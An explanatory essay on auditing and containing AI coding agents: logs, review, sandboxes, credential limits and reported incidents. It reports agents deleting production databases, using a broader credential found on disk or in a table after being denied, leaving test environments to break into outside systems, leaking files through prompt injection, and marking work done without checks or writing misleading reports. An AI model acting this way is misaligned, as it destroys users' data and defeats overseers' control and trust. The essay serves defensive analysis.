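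To repeat even the script's run, a reviewer needs a saved copy of its original inputs, including the payment records, and a test version of the payment service. The refund changed the account, so running the script again on live data might produce a different answer or issue a second refund.

### Complete logs that nobody can read

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports that 3,973 logs of coding agents attempting software repairs averaged 35,664 lines each. At one line per second, reading one log of average length would take almost ten hours.

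The length of an agent's log depends heavily on the scaffold. On the same set of repairs, Claude 4's logs averaged about 2,000 lines in OpenHands and 145,000 in SWE-agent. A gap that large probably reflects how each scaffold formats its log more than what the agent did.

Jyu and colleagues also asked five people to search sets of 25 logs for particular patterns, such as a command the agent had repeated at least 20 times. They got 2 of 25 answers right in total with SWE-agent's ordinary viewer, and 21 with a viewer that draws each run as a graph and merges repeated actions. Everyone used the ordinary viewer first, so practice may have helped with the second. The tasks also suited a visual search.

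*From Watching to Steering*, a somewhat larger study, found a smaller gap. In it, 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about agent runs. They were right 95% of the time and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace's structured view, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary logs. The difference between the studies suggests that ordinary logs are tolerable for examining one run but very poor for finding the run that matters.

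Many users read neither kind of log and rely on the message the agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, measured by the types of action in the log.

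A summary has to leave things out, so these figures alone don't show that the messages were bad. It is more worrying that the messages covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction. The further the agent strayed from its original plan, the more closely the messages resembled that plan, so they may be least reliable when the agent has improvised.

### What the final diff leaves out

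Programmers usually review an agent's work by reading the final diff. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer looking at a short diff after all the tests have passed. The run looks successful, but the reviewer may not have seen the riskiest decisions. If an agent opened a file of passwords, copied customer records to another server and then corrected one line of code, the diff would contain only the corrected line.

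The trace can also help reviewers find faults in the code. In one case, an agent adding a feature to a Python library wrote that its new code would still apply users' custom conversion rules. An AI reviewer that read this message tested the claim and found that the code did not apply them.

In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers examine 339 pieces of agent-written code. A model compared each piece with a reference solution to produce a list of problems to look for. Reviewers with the diff and the repository found 23.0% of the problems. Adding the full trace raised this to 25.9%, but it helped in only four of six configurations. Reviewers found 29.0% when given the agent's messages without the rest of the trace, and 30.4% when given a map linking claims to evidence. Seeing more of the record therefore did not always help reviewers find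 more problems, even though they can read very quickly.

People who review a coding agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who use coding agents, recruited through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific in August and September 2026. It kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

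The survey asked about seven kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. People who specifically inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven without close review, so some habits carry over. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one.

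These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command without checking it can be sensible. The survey also didn't ask about saved allow rules. But only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited agent actions, so many of the rest would have little record to consult if an approval turned out to be a mistake.

### Finished work that nobody checked

A record should also show whether the agent checked its work. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 sessions in which Khan used GitHub Copilot's coding agent for real work between April and October 2026. They split the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and found 893 in which the agent edited code. They then used software to look for any check after the last edit in each episode, such as running a test, building the program or opening the changed page in a browser.

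About one in four episodes (23.4%, 95% CI 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without a check. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files for them. For 57.8% of these items, it ran no check between the edit and the completion mark, so an auditor could not rely on the to-do list to show which work had been tested.

The study covers one developer and one product, and Khan judged the samples that the researchers used to correct the estimate. The study didn't count any testing Khan did outside the agent, but it counted failed tests as checks because the software detected only that a check had run.

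The same sessions show why saved tools need explicit links to the sessions that created them. When one session read a file that another had written, the median gap between the two was 8.8 days. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the 24 pairs of sessions that shared files.

Keeping everything in the logs is also dangerous. In 16 of the 45 sessions, the logs contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys, which appeared in 1,326 records in all. Khan and Kumar K S built a log that leaves out the text of prompts, commands and files, and it contained none of these strings. But an auditor using it couldn't read the commands an agent ran. A company could also keep the full text in a separate log, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date.

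### What OpenAI's security team can ask

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the records the company keeps when its staff use Codex. Ordinary security software records that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to connect to the network, but it can't link these events to what the user wanted. The Codex logs add the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and the connections that the network rules allowed or blocked.

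When an alert flags unusual behaviour by Codex, the security team can check the logs for what the user requested, which tool ran, what it returned and whether the action was approved. An AI agent examines the logs first, then security staff review its analysis to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from anything that needs escalation.

OpenAI doesn't report how often this analysis is right, and one study gives some reason to doubt it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whether logs supported 99 claims agents had made about their work. A person found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model accepted 37 of those. A stronger model might do better. OpenAI could check by having staff read a random sample of the logs without seeing the agent's analysis, then comparing their findings with it.

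Each kind of log also records things the other misses. For example, if Codex runs a script, its own log may contain a single command, while the security software may record each program the script starts.

### Behind the wall of a virtual machine

A sandbox can remove that second source of evidence. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. This isolation protects the user's other files and passwords. But an employer's endpoint-monitoring software, which checks each employee's computer for suspicious activity, detects the virtual machine only as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it.

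Anthropic acknowledged this after customers' security teams asked why their software couldn't monitor what happened inside. It partly addressed the problem by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but conceded that this was "not the same as live monitoring."

The remedy has since improved. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a live stream of events, in which an identifier links everything the agent did to the prompt that started it. However, an administrator has to set up the export, and current versions leave out prompt text and tool inputs unless the company turns them on. By default, a company could learn that a tool ran successfully but not what input the agent gave it. Sessions that start on the web or a phone never include prompt text or tool inputs.

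Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a trial service that lets large customers retrieve whole transcripts, including prompts, responses and tool calls, each attributed to a verified user. The service doesn't cover Claude Code on the web or sessions that run through other companies' cloud services.

Both remedies depend on Anthropic's software to report what Anthropic's agent did. That software also doesn't list the processes that a script starts inside the virtual machine, which the customer's own monitoring software would normally record.

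### Code as the record

Defenders of loose scaffolds have a good reply to much of this. A script is a record that engineers already know how to review, and version control keeps its history. In one respect, the refund script is easier to audit than the registry agent's calls, because a reviewer can read the exact rule for matching payments and run the script on a copy of last year's payments to see which customers it would have refunded.

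The reply works best for saved tools. Version control records only what someone chose to save, so it does not show one-off commands, files the agent read, or data the agent sent elsewhere.

It also assumes that the reviewer can program. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a woman without engineering training who used a coding agent to build a working healthcare platform that she couldn't have built alone. She couldn't realistically oversee it by reading all the code. In the refund case, the person who knows that customers sometimes buy two licences on one day may be a support clerk who can't read Python. The clerk could still check a list of the refunds the script would have made last month. Someone would have to run the script to produce that list, since the agent's description might be wrong.

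Volume is a problem even for programmers. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites one developer who reported committing 10,000 to 20,000 lines a week with coding agents, up from a few hundred. At 400 lines an hour, reading that much code would take 25 to 50 hours. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. Half said they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

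A company that relies on code as its record therefore has to choose which code people will read closely. The refund script is worth reading closely if it holds a payment key. If it can only list likely duplicates, as in the sandboxed version described earlier, reviewers can focus on the refund tool instead.

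## What limits the damage when an agent fails?

A good record lets the payments team explain a wrong refund, but only after the money has gone. Defenders of loose scaffolds would rather limit the loss in advance by restricting the agent's environment instead of its steps. If this works well enough, developers can drop fixed steps, short tool lists and most approval prompts.

Anthropic made much of the same argument in a May 2026 post on how it contains Claude. Better training and safeguards had made its agents fail less often, but the damage a failure could do had grown along with their access. By then, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic advises building the boundary first, then working on how the model behaves inside it.

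### Three places to run an agent's code

Anthropic's chat product runs code in a container, an isolated environment on the company's servers that can't reach the user's computer, so a mistake there can do little damage. But the agent also can't fix a project on the user's computer or return to its own files the next day.

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because it needs her files and shell. At first it asked permission for every file change, command and network connection. Anthropic then added a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that lets the agent read files and change those in the project folder but blocks network access by default. Permission prompts then fell by 84%.

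That figure measures interruptions and doesn't show how much harm was prevented. Fewer prompts may still help people read the ones that remain, because people quickly tire of approving them. The arrangement relies on the developer to understand shell commands, since a careless click can let a process outside the sandbox run a command unsandboxed.

Anthropic doesn't expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to judge shell commands. Cowork's virtual machine can reach only the folders the user shares and Claude's own settings folder. The user can share a folder as read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them.

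The virtual machine takes longer to start than a sandbox, and it shuts out the employer's monitoring software. At first, any failure during startup also made Cowork unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the loop that calls the model outside the virtual machine and kept the agent's code inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine no longer isolates those servers, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

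None of the three would do much to limit a refund. The payment company processes the refund, and a sandbox around the agent's code can only allow or block the request. The credential or the payment service has to limit the amount.

### What the boundaries missed

Claude Code prompts the user to confirm that they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws that let the software act on a folder's contents before the user had answered. In the simplest, it applied settings that came with a downloaded project. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read those settings only after the user agrees.

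In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an employee could be tricked into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. The employee pasted in what looked like a routine task but included an instruction to send out login credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An automated reviewer would have struggled to catch this because it compares the agent's actions with the user's request, which included sending the credentials. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have worked. This is good evidence for restricting the environment, since even interpreting the user's instructions perfectly wouldn't have prevented the leak.

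The third failure is evidence that those limits are hard to set. Cowork's code could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's service, which the product needs to function. But that service also accepts file uploads to any customer's account. An outside researcher showed that a prompt injection could make Cowork send a user's files to someone else this way. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, but it did not prevent the transfer. Anthropic now blocks requests to the service unless they belong to the user's own session.

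The company now suggests treating each address on its list as a "capability grant", rather than treating the list as a filter on destinations as it had before, because approving an address approves everything the agent can do there. In the refund case, a developer might approve the payment company's address to let the agent look up charges. The same address also accepts refunds, and perhaps changes to customers' details, if the credential permits them. Someone therefore has to list what each address allows, which is much the same work as maintaining a tool registry.

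Anthropic found that widely used components, such as the virtual machine software, held up, while its own network filter failed. Buyers may find such weaknesses hard to judge. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account but complained that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly. Some boundaries have failed completely. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later Anthropic assessment together describe four incidents in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

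### Putting a price on a missed action

A simple formula helps to compare a boundary with a better reviewer:

expected harm = actions × harmful share × share missed by review × damage per miss

A better model lowers the harmful share, a better reviewer lowers the share missed, and a boundary mainly lowers the damage per miss.

Suppose the support agent makes 1,000 refunds a month, mostly of $40, and 1% of them are wrong. If the reviewer misses 20% of the wrong ones, two get through. Now suppose someone alters the agent's saved script, and in one night it requests 2,000 wrong refunds. The reviewer approves them all because each looks like an ordinary refund. The table shows the most the company could lose in an ordinary month and on that night under each of three invented limits.

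| Limit | Damage per miss, at most | Ordinary month | One bad night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with a $100 cap per case | $100 | $200 | $200,000 |
| Same tool with a $2,000 daily limit | $100 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Payment credential allowing $5,000 per refund | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000,000 |

In an ordinary month, halving the reviewer's miss rate would save up to $5,000 if the agent kept the payment credential, while replacing the credential with the capped tool would save up to $9,800. Matching that larger saving through better review alone would require a reviewer that missed only 0.4% of wrong refunds, a far lower miss rate than any reviewer described earlier achieved on overeager actions. With the capped tool and no reviewer, losses would be at most $1,000, a tenth of the maximum with the credential and a reviewer.

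The daily limit makes no difference in an ordinary month, but it matters most on the bad night. If such a night came once in ten years, it would add about $1,700 a month to the average loss under the $100 cap, and only about $17 with the daily limit. The cap alone does little against thousands of small mistakes. If every payment were $40, the script could lose $80,000 with either the capped tool or the credential. (The daily limit resets, of course, so someone has to notice the problem within a few days.)

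These limits also block legitimate refunds. Customers owed more than $100 have to wait for staff. If a billing fault charged 200 customers $40 twice in one day, the daily limit would stop the agent after 50 refunds, and the other 150 customers would have to wait.

Containment therefore matters more than a better reviewer when one missed mistake can do great harm, or when the same mistake can pass review many times. A better reviewer matters more when no boundary can reduce the harm from a single missed mistake. For example, an agent that emails one customer's payment history to another uses the same permission it needs for ordinary replies. The company can limit how many emails the agent sends, but that doesn't reduce the harm one email can do.

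An increase in the number of actions can also cancel some of the benefit. Developers often sandbox an agent so that it can run unattended, and it may then take far more actions. If it takes ten times as many, the damage per miss has to fall by 90% to keep the expected harm the same.

### Three deletions

Press reports are a poor guide to which boundary failed. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole series of a reality show. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reported agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could open. They corrected 76, and the sources contradicted another two, including the Swedish story.

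Reports also mix accidents with demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of 487 records, separates harm that someone suffered from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. The Cowork flaw would probably count as possible harm. Someone was harmed in each of the next three cases.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He said the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature restored it.

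Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident as a project whose software tests used the production database, so that running the tests wiped it. Current models ran the tests and wiped the database in about half of the sessions. In a matched version, the tests used a temporary database, and all 15 sessions left the production data intact. The researchers didn't have Replit's logs, so the rebuild supports the reported cause but can't establish exactly what the agent did.

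A fixed workflow could have blocked every change during the freeze, but nobody could have written its steps in advance because Lemkin was designing the application as he went. A tool list with no database tools would have failed in the rebuild if the agent could still run tests. A separate development database would have prevented the loss with only a little more work for the developer, such as supplying realistic test data and copying approved changes across.

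**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was working on staging, a test copy of the system. It had a problem with a credential, found another with broader permissions in an unrelated file, and used that credential to delete the wrong storage volume.

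Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the credential gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway already offered credentials with narrower access, but Abdelwahab conceded that its website didn't make the right choice obvious. Deletions made through the website could be undone for 48 hours, but those made through Railway's API took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

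Crane had begun rebuilding records from payments and emails, but Railway later confirmed to Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement. The agent's written apology, in which it admitted to guessing, is weak evidence of why it acted.

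A fixed workflow would have stopped at the credential problem and called an engineer, who would have had to do the repair. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own list of predefined tools, and argues that an agent using it can't "go rogue". But this agent could have bypassed the list, because it could run commands and read a powerful credential from the disk. A sandbox like Claude Code's would still have let it read that credential. The sandbox's network rule would have blocked the deletion unless someone had approved Railway's address for the staging work, and someone probably would have. Giving the agent access only to a credential limited to staging would have prevented the deletion and still let it do all its assigned work.

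In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that in December 2025 Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), not AI. It confirmed a disruption to one tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, but denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

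Both accounts could be true, since an agent can make a bad choice but be able to carry it out only because its permissions are too broad. Amazon doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the role.

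A workflow or tool list that let the agent update the environment but not delete it would have prevented this interruption. A narrower role could have done the same. In either case, engineers would have had to rebuild broken environments themselves. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access. A second person must approve the access but not each action the agent then takes, so engineers wait only once. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access for agents.

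### When the harm needs the same access as the work

These cases suggest that changing the environment can reduce failures even when the agent stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested this more widely, with 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. When the researchers removed the hazard identified as the cause in the incident report, such as the shared database, the models made the mistake in at most 1% of runs.

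But the researchers designed the second version so that the harm couldn't happen, and checked that even a model told to be reckless didn't cause it. The 1% confirms that the harm depended on the hazard. It doesn't show that a company could have spotted the hazard beforehand or removed it without losing useful work. Harm also fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the researchers left the hazard in place and added a warning after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Someone has to know about a hazard to write the warning, but the agent keeps all its access.

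Narrow permissions did less well in a direct test. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested six small open models on routine jobs, such as tidying up or freeing disk space, on nine database systems. It compared the default permissions with narrower ones based mostly on the vendors' advice. The narrower permissions generally stopped agents from deleting whole tables but still let them delete individual rows.

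On two of the systems, this prevented all loss of original data. On four others, including the widely used PostgreSQL and MySQL, the loss hardly changed. Between a third and a little over half of the remaining loss came from a prompt injection with instructions to delete rows, which the permissions allowed. A company could forbid deleting rows too, but then the agent couldn't do ordinary jobs such as removing a cancelled order.

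The model also mattered about as much as the database, so the choice of model was still important in a safer environment. Under default permissions, the share of trials with permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models and from zero to 15% across databases. In more than half of the trials with permanent loss, the agent had deleted only a backup copy.

Some agents also tried to get around the narrower permissions, much as the PocketOS agent had. Kaya and colleagues had left an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied a request, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw the credential. Larger models may behave differently, and the researchers did this analysis after seeing their first results.

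Backups help when the permissions fail. In a separate test without any model, Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four database systems, and the vendors' minimum backup setup recovered all the protected data. But many people have no such backup. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some of it, though people may be more likely to report a loss they can't undo.

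A backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. In February 2026, a coding agent working for the education site DataTalks.Club deleted the production database along with its automatic backups. The site got its data back a day later only because AWS support had kept another copy internally. PocketOS was similarly lucky that Railway kept its own backups elsewhere.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classified 547 safety failures by coding agents and found data loss in 31.1% and a breach in 18.5%. A company can prepare for data loss by keeping backups, but a backup can't recall a leaked file or an email sent to the wrong customer, so the boundary around the agent has to stop a breach before it happens.
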